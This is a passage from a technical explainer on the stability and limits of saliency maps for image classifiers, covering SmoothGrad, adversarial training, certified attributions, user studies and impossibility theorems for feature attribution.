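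A change in the map correctly reflects the classifier when the classifier itself switches from one kind of evidence to another. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that branches on one feature. Two inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 for that feature may take different branches, where the decision depends on entirely different features. A faithful explanation has to change between them, just as a faithful map of the invented horse classifier had to move from the copyright tag to the fence.

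Some instability is unavoidable if the map is supposed to show how to change the decision. Suppose a classifier labels an image "train" when the brightness of one pixel is below 0.2 or above 0.8. At 0.49, the smallest change that produces that label is to darken the pixel, and at 0.51 it is to brighten it. If the map shows the right direction in both cases, its value for that pixel must either jump from negative to positive or pass through 0, where it shows no direction. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves more generally that, for any measure of usefulness, there is a classifier with a smoothly varying score for which no method can both avoid jumps and always show a useful way to change the decision.

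For the max classifier, the gradient map of image A is exact for tiny changes but a poor guide to larger ones. Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 1.00, and brightening the second by the same amount raises it by 0.98, while the gradient of (10, 0) predicts rises of 1 and 0. Darkening the first pixel by 0.1 lowers the score by only 0.02, where the gradient predicts a drop of 1. The map contains no error, but someone who sees colour on the first pixel and concludes that the second did not matter has misunderstood the classifier.

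The classifier itself is stable in the ordinary sense. If neither pixel changes by more than 0.002, its score cannot change by more than 0.02, and only its gradient jumps. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) distinguishes a model's sensitivity from that of its explanation and notes that the explanation can be more sensitive. The Shapley values for images A and B are almost the same, so the instability comes from combining this classifier with a particular calculation. The changes in coding are even clearer evidence against some of the methods, because the two networks respond identically to every digit.

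A gradient can also depend on features of the network that have no effect on its answers for real images. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the same value in every photograph a classifier receives. The scores $5x_1 + 5x_2$, $10x_1$ and $10x_2$ then agree on every photograph, but their gradient maps are (5, 5), (10, 0) and (0, 10). *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) applies a theorem that covers such cases. If real images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible images, a network's gradients in directions that lead off the surface can take any value without affecting its answers on the surface. Adding invisible noise to an image usually moves it off the surface. The gradient map may then accurately describe how the network would treat images that no camera produces.

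Whether this instability matters depends on what the map is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that someone debugging a classifier may want the map to include every unstable influence. They think the map may have to be more stable than the classifier itself for someone who wants to learn about the subject of the images, because that person needs the features the classifier uses consistently. The distinction is reasonable, since a developer can learn something from a map that changes sharply between similar images, but a doctor using the map to decide where to take a biopsy needs it to highlight the same region in a second, nearly identical scan.

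A tester can find out which kind of instability a map has by looking inside the network. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes comparing the change in the map with the change in the network's internal representation or its output, as well as with the change in the image. In the two-unit version of the max classifier, the units' outputs hardly change, from 4.99 and 0.02 for image A to 5.01 and 0 for image B, although the gradient map flips. In the horse classifier, by contrast, the units that respond to the tag and the fence would exchange roles.

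Covering parts of the image is a simpler check, and it needs no access to the network's internals. For the truck example, the tester would cover the cloud with a grey patch in both the original and the disturbed photograph, then do the same with the truck. If covering the cloud lowers the score sharply only in the disturbed photograph, the disturbance has changed what the classifier relies on, and the map's shift reflects that change. If the score still depends on the truck in both, the new map is misleading about where the evidence is, even if its gradients are correct. If neither patch makes much difference, the tester should cover both areas at once, because each may contain enough evidence on its own. Ghorbani and colleagues report no such check, so their results do not show which explanation is right for the truck.

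## Making maps steadier, and what that costs

A developer can make an unstable heat map steadier by averaging many maps, training a steadier classifier, or keeping only the parts of the map that are provably stable. All three methods also change what the map describes, and retraining can make the classifier much less accurate.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Gradient maps may be speckled and unsteady because the gradient changes sharply between images that look the same. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) tested this by gradually adding very faint noise to a photograph and tracking the gradient at one pixel. The first and last images looked identical, and the network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient changed a great deal. They concluded that the gradient averaged over nearby images would be more meaningful than the gradient at any single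 image.

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image, makes a gradient map, repeats this with fresh noise and averages the maps:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M(x+\epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here $n$ is the number of copies and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps when $\sigma$ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. With 50 copies, the method takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient map.

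For the max classifier, the shift from image A, (0.501, 0.499), to image B, (0.499, 0.501), flipped the gradient from (10, 0) to (0, 10). If we make many copies of each image and add noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each pixel, the first pixel is brighter in 50.6% of the copies of A and 49.4% of the copies of B. Averaging the gradients over these copies gives (5.06, 4.94) for A and (4.94, 5.06) for B. The distance between the two maps was 5,000 times the distance between the images, and averaging reduces that ratio to 56.

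These figures assume an unlimited number of copies. With 50 copies, chance typically moves each attribution by about 0.7, which is six times the difference between the averaged maps of A and B. Comparisons of maps before and after a change should therefore use the same 50 noise patterns for both images. In this example, the two maps would then be identical more than half the time.

The ranking still flips after averaging, since the first pixel comes first for A and second for B. Software that rescales each map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1 would still draw (1, 0) and (0, 1). *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) shows that overall distance can also be misleading for real images. Of two altered maps, the one closer to the original shared only 36% of the original's top 50 pixels, while the more distant one shared 92%.

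It is also unclear whether averaging removes noise or information. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision. They judged their maps by eye on 200 photographs, partly by whether the colour fell on the object and not the background, which tests how plausible the maps look but not how accurately they reflect the network's decision.

The noise also pushes some pixels outside the valid brightness range. A black pixel becomes darker than black in half of the copies, and the gradient is then computed for an image that cannot exist. According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), these invalid values add further noise to almost every SmoothGrad map. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a version of SmoothGrad that keeps every copy within the valid range. It also notes that an averaged map describes the image itself slightly less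 precisely than the plain gradient does.

### Smoother units and adversarial training

Replacing a ReLU with a softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1+e^{\beta z})$, rounds off the corner where the max classifier's map flips. A smaller $\beta$ makes the curve gentler. In the two-unit version of the classifier, $10x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(10x_1 - 10x_2)$, a softplus with $\beta = 1$ changes the gradient for image A from (10, 0) to (5.05, 4.95), which is almost the same as SmoothGrad's result.

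Lim, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, describe replacing ReLU with softplus as identical to SmoothGrad and say that it partially protects against attacks. The two methods are equivalent for a single ReLU if the noise has the right distribution, but not in general for a deep network. Softplus also changes the classifier's scores. Image A's score, for example, rises from 5.01 to 5.69. If a developer uses the softplus network only to draw maps and the original network to make decisions, the maps don't explain the network that makes the decisions.

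Adversarial training changes the weights instead. For each training image, a program searches for the small change that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the correct label and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, which measures how wrong the answer is. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that networks trained this way have gradient maps that line up better with the image. This makes the maps more plausible but not necessarily more faithful.

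Adversarial training aims for steady answers, but the max classifier illustrates that the map can change even when the answer is steady. Chen and colleagues therefore train the network to keep the ranking of pixels steady. Their method, R2ET, rewards a wide gap between the attributions of the top pixels and those of the rest, and penalises large second derivatives. Both parts matter because two pixels swap places when their gradients change by more than the gap between them. R2ET also avoids the repeated search for the worst change that makes adversarial training slow.

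### Training on degraded photographs

Blur can move a map much further than faint noise does. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of a person and a fish. After moderate blurring, the network still classified the photograph as "fish", but Grad-CAM highlighted the person or the background. Further training on blurred photographs improved a network's predictions but did not restore its maps.

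Debiased-CAM adds the map to the training:

1. Train a classifier on clean photographs and make a Grad-CAM map of each one.
2. Blur or tint the photographs, or change their lighting.
3. Train a new classifier on the degraded photographs, with one penalty for wrong labels and another for maps that differ from the clean photograph's map.

The new classifiers gave better answers, and their maps were closer to the clean ones. On photographs from wearable cameras, the correlation with the clean maps rose by up to 229% compared with an ordinary network. Further training without the map penalty raised the correlation by less than 44%.

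In a user study, 155 participants tried to identify what a photograph showed. With mild blur, they made errors in 9.5% of cases when shown the new maps and 18.2% when shown an ordinary network's maps. With strong blur, the new maps did not improve their answers, but participants still rated these maps as more truthful and more helpful.

Zhang and colleagues call similarity to the clean map "faithfulness", but they concede that the shifted maps truly reflect how the ordinary network reached its decisions. If that network classified the blurred fish by the person beside it, the map correctly marked the person. Retraining may have led the new network to use the fish, or it may have led it to produce the required map while still relying on the person. Covering the fish and the person in turn would help to tell these cases apart. Zhang and colleagues warn that someone could use this kind of training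 to make an unfair model look fair.

### Adversarial training with a blur inside the network

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, combine adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. After the first block of layers, their network blurs each feature map $A$ with a filter of three by three cells, mixes the results using learned weights and adds them to the originals:

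$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(G_\sigma(A)\big)$$

The blur $G_\sigma$ evens out sharp differences between neighbouring cells, which should make the gradient vary less from one image to the next. The sum still includes the original feature maps, so it keeps their detail.

They trained networks in three ways on each of three collections: Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small grey pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10, and ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes. They tested the maps on 1,000 images that all three versions of a network had classified correctly. These are the results for plain gradient maps:

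| Collection and measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST: accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST: instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST: fidelity | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10: instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10: fidelity | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
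| ImageNette: accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette: instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ImageNette: fidelity | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

On ImageNette, the network trained with the combined method made about nine times as many errors as one trained the ordinary way, and its accuracy under attack was still only 13.5%.

Whether the maps became steadier depends on the measure. When Bhusal and colleagues added noise that left the label unchanged, adversarial training made the maps from before and after the noise more similar, and smoothing helped further. The instability figures in the table divide the relative change in the map by the change in the class scores, so lower is better. By this measure, however, adversarial training made the maps less stable, and smoothing only partly reversed the effect. The same was true of integrated gradients, although a second table in the paper gives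 a different value for CIFAR-10 that would make smoothing slightly better than ordinary training.

Bhusal and colleagues see this as a hidden drawback of adversarial training, but the result is hard to interpret because the measure divides the change in the map by the change in the scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that noise changes the map by 20% in both networks, but changes the scores by 0.10 in the ordinary network and 0.05 in the adversarially trained one. The measure is then 2 for the first and 4 for the second, although both maps changed by the same amount. Adversarial training is supposed to make the scores change less, so some of the apparent damage may come from steadier scores rather than less steady maps.

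The fidelity figures come from ROAD, a deletion test that replaces the removed pixels with noisy estimates instead of a flat colour. Smoothing scored higher than ordinary training in five of six comparisons across gradients and integrated gradients. But each column covers a different classifier, and a classifier that fails more easily when pixels are missing can score higher without having better maps.

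Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The students did not know which network had produced each map. When they rated whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision, on a scale from 1 to 5, the averages were 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. The average ratings for trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, in the same order. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% found the smoothed version easiest to understand.

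Even the highest average trust rating was barely above the midpoint of the scale. The networks whose maps the students trusted more also made about twice as many errors on these two collections. The students were judging single classifications, not whole networks, but cleaner maps had not helped them notice which network was more reliable.

### Maps with a guarantee

A steadier map may still give way to a cleverer attack. A certificate rules this out for all changes up to a certain size. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels, and their procedure works with any heat-map method:

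1. Make maps of many noisy copies of the image.
2. In each map, mark a fixed share of the pixels, the highest-ranked ones, as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. Certify a pixel if it falls in the same group in more than a share $\tau$ of the copies. Otherwise, leave it without a verdict.

The guarantee covers changes smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts the share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the pixel values. If it is below $R$, a certified pixel stays in the same group in most noisy copies of the changed image. Because the shares are estimates from a sample, the guarantee holds with high confidence but not with certainty.

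For the max classifier, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.9$ give $R = 0.128$. Suppose one of the two pixels is marked as important in each copy. For image A, the first pixel ranks first in only 50.6% of the copies, so neither pixel is certified. For an image of (0.6, 0.4), it ranks first in 92%, so both pixels are certified. The worst change allowed to this second image would still leave the first pixel ranked first in about 55% of the copies.

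The same radius covers very little change in a full-size photograph. Changing each of the 150,528 values by one brightness step out of 255 gives a total change of 1.52, about 12 times the radius. Changing every value by 8 steps, the limit in the attack that moved the highlight from the truck to the cloud, gives 12.2. Certifying against that with $\tau = 0.9$ would take noise with a standard deviation more than nine times the range from black to white, which would make the photograph unrecognizable. The certificate allows larger changes when they affect few pixels, such as a change of 32 steps in a single value.

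Earlier certificates cover the map as a whole. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) guarantees a minimum overlap between the top pixels of averaged maps before and after a change to the image. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) certifies maps averaged over uniform noise. *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (2023) proves that the top $k$ pixels stay within a larger set of top-ranked pixels, but its test network had only four convolutional layers and took 48-by-48-pixel images.

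Anani and colleagues compared 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers and concluded that LRP and RISE offered the best balance of stability, localisation and fidelity. The certificate covers only stability, so the broken program that always colours the top-right corner would receive a certificate for every pixel.

### When a map ought to move

Stability cannot be the only goal, because a blank map is perfectly stable but contains no information. It is harder to determine how much information a useful map loses when someone makes it steadier.

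An averaged map describes the neighbourhood of an image. For the image (0.6, 0.4), the max classifier's gradient is (10, 0), which is correct because the second pixel has no effect until it is brighter than the first. The averaged gradient is about (9.2, 0.8), because the second pixel is brighter in 8% of the noisy copies. This is the exact gradient of a different classifier, whose score is the max classifier's average over those copies. For image A, that score would be 5.56 instead of 5.01.

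Near a tie, the averaged map may still be the more useful one. For image A, it correctly shows that brightening either pixel noticeably would raise the score by about the same amount.

A map should change when the classifier relies on different cues, as the invented horse classifier does when a photograph is darker. SmoothGrad rarely hides this switch, because its random noise almost cancels out across a whole photograph. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically changes the average brightness by only 0.0003. Debiased-CAM's training is more likely to hide the switch, because it penalises the network for any difference between the maps of the light and dark versions.

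Lim and colleagues derived a trade-off between the stability of a map and its accuracy. Their method, RelEx, looks for a mask $m$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The classifier should still recognise noisy copies of the image after the program multiplies them by the mask, and the total of the mask's values, $\|m\|_1$, should be small. If $\alpha$ is how far the image can move before the masked version loses its class, then

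$$\alpha \ge \frac{c}{\|m\|_1}\cdot\frac{2}{\|\Delta g\| + 2\|g\|}$$

Here $g$ is a gradient of the masked image's log-probability, $\Delta g$ is how much $g$ changes over that distance, and $c$ is the safety margin, or how much the loss can rise before the predicted class changes.

An emptier mask has a smaller $\|m\|_1$, which raises the guaranteed distance, but it also gives the classifier less information, which lowers $c$. In an invented example, the mask's total is 10,000 and $c$ is 0.6, so the first fraction is 0.00006. If halving the total lowers $c$ to 0.5, the fraction rises to 0.0001. If it lowers $c$ to 0.2, the fraction falls to 0.00004, and the map has lost both detail and stability. With an empty mask, the classifier normally cannot recognise anything, and the formula gives no guarantee.

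Lim and colleagues also claim that accuracy increases with the mask's total. This is plausible, because a fuller mask hides less, but the inequality they cite does not prove it. The inequality only sets an upper limit on the loss, and that limit rises with the total. Accuracy here also shows only that the classifier recognises the masked image, not what it used in the original.

Tan (2025), in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, proposes a measure that penalises maps for staying the same when the class probability changes. A program hides random combinations of image segments, 5,000 times per image, and records how much the class probability and the map change. It then scores each segment by its influence on the class probability and by its influence on the map. The measure is the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. A map that is always blank would get no credit,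 because no segment influences it.

For handwritten digits, most methods averaged above 0.6. On CIFAR-10, DeepLIFT scored highest, at 0.351. Grad-CAM fell to 0.052, and LRP fell from 0.609 to −0.012, no better than a random map. However, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients did well for a transformer trained on ImageNet, and 21 participants also rated both methods relatively highly. Tan did not test SmoothGrad, so the results do not show whether averaging weakens the match.

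An accurate map can score low on this measure. Hiding a segment can change a linear classifier's output but never its gradient map, so the measure would show no correlation even though the map describes the classifier perfectly. A map of contributions, such as one from integrated gradients, should change in the same test because the hidden segment no longer contributes what it did before.

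## Looking for general features that the map leaves out

A heat map only highlights locations in an image, so it can be faithful and stable and still leave out what decided the classifier's answer. Some properties a classifier may use, such as the colour balance of a photograph or the way an animal's parts fit together, don't belong to any single location. To find them, a tester usually has to change the whole image or combine several changes.

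### Properties without a location

Suppose a classifier's score for "horse" is the average green value of the image, because most of the horses in its training photographs stood on grass. In one photograph, grass covers 60% of the image and has a green value of 0.5, and everything else has a green value of 0.1. The score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.34. Integrated gradients with a black baseline correctly attributes 0.30 of this, or 88%, to the grass. But the classifier responds to green of any kind. Replacing the grass with a wall of the same green would leave the score unchanged, and a desert scene with a strong enough green tint would score just as high. A viewer who saw only the map would conclude that the classifier recognises grass.

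The gradient map of this classifier has the same value at every pixel, so software that rescales each map from its lowest value to its highest has no differences to display.

Background tone causes a similar problem. If a classifier responds to how dark the background is compared with the animal, its evidence is the difference between the two areas. A map can colour the background, the animal or both, but it can't show that the classifier is comparing them.

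A map can trace an object's outline without showing whether the classifier relies on its overall shape. The classifier may need the whole contour, or it may use short pieces of edge that would count just as much if they were scattered around the image. A map also doesn't show whether the arrangement of parts matters. A map that colours a head and four legs looks the same whether or not the classifier needs the head to be above the legs.

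It is even harder to see from a heat map that a classifier relies on the absence of something. Suppose a classifier answers "horse" when it finds four legs and no stripes. In a photograph of a brown horse, the plain flank is decisive, but covering it with a grey patch adds no stripes, so the score stays the same and the occlusion map leaves the flank blank. The effect of stripes can appear only in a map of a different image. In a photograph of a zebra, a map for "horse" that keeps negative values can mark the stripes as evidence against the class.

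Alqaraawi and colleagues ran into this problem with real photographs. When their network failed to recognise an animal, the heat map usually highlighted very little, which showed that evidence was lacking but not what was missing.

### Stripes and four legs

Maps also leave out how a classifier combines features. Suppose a classifier gives "zebra" a score of 1 if an image contains both stripes and four legs, and 0 otherwise. The table compares it with a classifier that adds half a point for each feature and one that gives a score of 1 if either is present.

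| | Needs both | Adds them up | Accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with stripes and four legs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score with stripes only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Score with four legs only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Score with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values for stripes and legs | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Drop from covering stripes, or legs | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |

For a photograph of a zebra, the Shapley values are the same for all three classifiers. In the classifier that needs both features, the feature added second raises the score from 0 to 1, and in the classifier that accepts either, the feature added first does. Averaged over the two possible orders, each feature gets one half in both cases. All three maps therefore colour the stripes and the legs equally, although the classifiers give a striped towel scores of 0, 0.5 and 1.

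Covering one feature at a time distinguishes the classifiers better, but only if the map keeps its original values. If software rescales each map to its own maximum, the maps for the classifier that needs both features and the one that adds them up look the same again.

The missing information is a property of the pair, and four runs of the classifier are enough to calculate it:

$$S(\text{both}) - S(\text{stripes}) - S(\text{legs}) + S(\text{neither})$$

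The result is 1 for the classifier that needs both features, 0 for the one that adds them up and −1 for the one that accepts either. A heat map can't show this number. An image cut into 50 segments has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, so a tester can't check every combination, but checking one suspected pair takes little work.

### What people noticed with and without maps

Alqaraawi and colleagues also tested whether maps change which features people think a classifier uses. Their 64 participants had technical backgrounds, though not necessarily in machine learning. The study used the classifier from the train example, a VGG16 network trained first on ImageNet and then on photographs that could each contain several kinds of object. The researchers deliberately kept its performance below the best available so that it would have weaknesses for participants to find. They made the maps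 with LRP because people in pilot studies preferred its contours to LIME's patches.

Each participant considered 14 new photographs, seven for the class "cat" and seven for "horse". Each photograph came with 12 similar training photographs. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of these, missed it in three and wrongly detected it in three. The participants listed two or three features that they thought the network was sensitive to, then predicted whether it would recognise the animal in the new photograph. They earned £8, plus 50p for each correct prediction.

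The study had a two-by-two design. Half of the participants saw heat maps beside the training photographs. Independently of this, half saw bar charts of the network's ten highest class scores, so some people saw both and some saw neither. Participants never saw a map of the new photograph, so they had to apply what they had learned from the training photographs.

People with maps predicted the network's output correctly 60.7% of the time, against 55.1% for people without them. That difference is less than one extra correct prediction in 14. If maps had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about one study in 22 (p = 0.045). The bar charts had no significant effect, and neither they nor the maps changed how confident people were.

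In 67.3% of their predictions, participants expected the network to be right, but it was right on only six of the 14 photographs. Across all groups, they correctly predicted its output for 79.4% of its right answers, 46.9% of its false reports and 36.7% of its misses.

The paper's conclusion gives different figures for the errors, 49.2% for false reports and 43.8% for misses. These are probably the results for people with maps, since together with 79.4% for right answers they give an overall average of 60.6%. If so, people without maps predicted only about 30% of the misses, and almost all the benefit of maps came from photographs the network got wrong. That would be encouraging for anyone who wants to anticipate errors, but it rests on eight photographs, and Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design does not support conclusions about separate types of outcome.

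The maps had a much larger effect on which features people named. After excluding two participants who misunderstood the question, the researchers sorted the answers into features that a map could highlight, such as ears, fur or a saddle, and general ones, such as background, colour or image quality. Features that a map could highlight made up 83.9% of the answers from people with maps and 54.6% from people without. For horses, people with maps named legs, outline, tail and belly more often than people without maps, and background and colour less often.

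Alqaraawi and colleagues think that the maps may have distracted people from the general features, but they call this unclear. The share of named features that are local does not show whether it happened. For example, someone who names three local features and two general ones has a local share of 60%. If a map helps that person notice five more local features, the share rises to 80%, even if they still name both general ones. However, participants listed only two or three features per photograph, so extra local features may have left less room for general ones.

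The study also did not establish which features the network used. People without maps may have named the background because they expected it to matter, and they may have been wrong. Counting "outline" as a local feature is a further complication, because some of the people who named it may have learned about shape from the contours that LRP traces, whether or not the network used the contour as a whole.

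In *Understanding the Role of Explanations in Computer Vision Applications*, a thesis covering four user studies, Alqaraawi (2022) also concludes that heat maps improve people's predictions only moderately. Alqaraawi and colleagues recommend showing maps together with a measure taken over many images, such as how much the score for "cat" depends on a visible nose, or on brightness and contrast.

### When the classifier's own focus is local

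A map of small parts leaves out much less if the classifier works from small parts. Imagine a classifier that cuts an image into 49 patches, scores each patch separately for "zebra" and adds up the scores. Shuffling the patches would not change its answer. A map of the 49 scores would fully show how the patches combined, but not what the classifier had found inside each one.

*Learning Visual Representations for Transfer Learning by Suppressing Texture* (Mishra, Shah and colleagues, 2020) describes two older results suggesting that ordinary convolutional networks might not be very different from this. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that networks trained on ImageNet relied more on texture than on shape. Brendel and Bethge showed in 2019 that networks could classify images very well using only small areas of each one. The second result shows that small areas contain enough evidence to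 classify most ImageNet photographs, but an ordinary network with access to the whole image may still use more.

Training can reduce the reliance on texture. Mishra and colleagues added training images in which they had smoothed away faint variations in brightness but kept strong edges. The amount of smoothing at each point depends on

$$c = e^{-(\|\nabla I\|/K)^2}$$

where $\|\nabla I\|$ is how steeply the brightness changes there, and $K$ was 20. A change of 5 gives a value of 0.94, so the faint texture blurs. A change of 60 gives about 0.0001, so the edge stays sharp. The new networks did better on several collections, with the largest improvement, up to 11.49%, on sketches, which have almost no texture.

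A network that resists changes in texture does not necessarily use overall shape, however. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does Resistance to Style-Transfer Equal Global Shape Bias?*, tested this by making two scrambled versions of each of 2,400 ImageNet photographs. The scrambled images keep the local patterns but lose the arrangement. To make one, a program starts with random noise and adjusts it until certain statistics match those of the photograph. For each pair of feature maps $A^a$ and $A^b$ in a trained network, the statistic is

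$$G_{ab} = \sum_p A^a_p A^b_p$$

where $p$ runs over all locations. The sum records which patterns occur together, but moving every location around would leave it unchanged, so it contains no information about where they occur.

The researchers then gave networks the original and its two scrambled versions, and counted how often the original's final internal representation was the most different of the three. Random guessing would pick the original a third of the time. They also ran the test on 32 people, who saw the three images for 0.8 seconds and picked the odd one out.

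| Viewer or network | Original picked out |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures | 52.6% |
| ResNet-50 with ordinary training | 69.4% |
| People | 85.5% |
| Vision transformer trained as a masked autoencoder | 93.7% |

The ResNet-50 trained on altered textures had the best score on the usual test of shape against texture, yet it did worse here than the ordinary version. Transformers trained on labels had no clear advantage over convolutional networks, although they can relate distant parts of an image directly. The transformer that beat people had learned by filling in hidden patches of images, so training mattered more than the type of network. These networks date from 2023 or earlier, and classifiers in use in 2026 may score differently.

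The test also measures something slightly different from what a classifier uses. A network may detect that an image has lost its arrangement without using that fact to choose a class, and the two scrambled images may share traces of the program that made them. Even so, the test is better evidence than the heat map that Wen and colleagues show beside it. Their SmoothGrad map of a network trained on altered textures highlighted an owl's eye, which they took as a sign that the network still focused on local features. But a heat map can't highlight an arrangement, so it would probably look local whether or not the network used one.

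Someone with a particular classifier can test general features directly by changing one property of the whole image, such as removing the colour, darkening the background or shuffling square tiles, and measuring how far the class score falls over a few hundred photographs. Shuffling tiles creates artificial edges that could lower the score by themselves. To allow for this, the tester can draw lines along the same borders without moving the tiles and compare the two drops. Pooling heat maps over many photographs helps to find a recurring region, but not a property that has no particular location.

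### When attributions are no better than guessing

People often read an attribution as a prediction. If the map colours an animal's legs strongly, they expect that changing the legs would change the score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that for some of the most common methods, such predictions can be no better than random guesses.

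Their theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in score from the baseline. In the case that matters here, where the score is a sum of separate terms, one for each pixel, linearity means that each pixel receives the attribution its own term would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the set of possible classifiers must be rich enough to include ones that behave in any chosen way near the image and compensate elsewhere. Neural networks can easily do this. Second, the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the prediction is about, to leave room for the compensation.

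An invented example with one pixel shows how the proof works. The pixel's value is 0.8 in the image and 0 in the baseline, and all three classifiers give the baseline a score of 0.

| How the score changes as the pixel brightens | Score at 0.8 | Attribution | Score at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily at a rate of 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Rises at a rate of 5 up to 0.4, then stays level | 2 | 2 | 2 |
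| Rises at a rate of 5 up to 0.6, then falls at the same rate | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

The attribution is 2 for all three classifiers, because it depends only on the scores at 0 and 0.8. Brightening the pixel raises one classifier's score, lowers another's and doesn't change the third's.

Suppose someone who sees the attribution answers "brightening will raise the score" with probability $p$. For the classifier that rises steadily, the answer is right with probability $p$. For the one that falls, it is right with probability $1-p$. These add up to 1, just as they would for someone who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin. In general, if sensitivity is the chance of correctly answering yes in the least favourable case, and specificity is the chance of correctly answering no,

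$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

This worst-case result proves that a rich set of classifiers contains pairs that we cannot distinguish from their attributions. Attributions may be more reliable for a trained network, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found results close to random guessing in experiments with images, so the problem isn't confined to contrived functions.

The theorem does not cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME. In the one-pixel example, the gradient at 0.8 is 2.5, 0 or −5, depending on the classifier, so it tells all three apart. But it could not tell the first from a fourth classifier whose output rises at the same rate until 0.81 and then falls steeply.

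Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about this weakness of gradients in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible classifiers to a less complex set than the prediction alone does. They measure a set's complexity by how well its functions can fit random labels. A classifier's gradient at one image is not informative if all we know about the classifier is that its score varies smoothly, because a smooth function can match the score and gradient at that image and still take almost any values at other images.

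The gradient becomes informative if both it and its rate of change are known to be small enough. If the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, the error in a prediction based on it is limited:

$$|S(x+\delta) - S(x) - \nabla S(x)\cdot\delta| \le \tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\delta\|^2$$

With $\beta = 2$, a change to the image of size 0.1 gives an error of at most 0.01. But general features usually involve much larger changes. Recolouring a standard ImageNet photograph so that each of its 150,528 values shifts by 0.1 is a change of size 38.8, which raises the limit on the error to about 1,505. That limit is too loose to make a gradient map useful for predicting the recoloured photograph's score.

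Günther and colleagues are right that a heat map does not show whether the classifier is simple or whether the explanation holds across a whole neighbourhood of inputs, so whoever relies on the map has to get that information elsewhere. They also conclude that a one-image explanation is meaningless unless the developer vouches for one or the other. That is too strong for image classifiers, at least for now, because the paper covers only tables of data and leaves images to future research, and a network trained on photographs is not an arbitrary smooth function.

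Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the classifier repeatedly to find out. In the one-pixel example, one extra run at 0.9 gives the answer that the attribution could not. The tests with tinted photographs and shuffled tiles work the same way. These tests are limited to questions that someone has thought to ask, whereas a map can draw attention to a copyright tag that nobody suspected.

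### Naming concepts as well as places

Some newer methods add words to the map. *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) builds on the method that Achtibat and colleagues used for the northern flicker. In that method, a person had to look at each channel's example images and name the concept they shared, meaning a visual pattern such as "scaly texture". In LLEXICORP, GPT-4o, a language model that also accepts images, names the concepts instead. It then relates each name to the highlighted part of the photograph and writes a summary.

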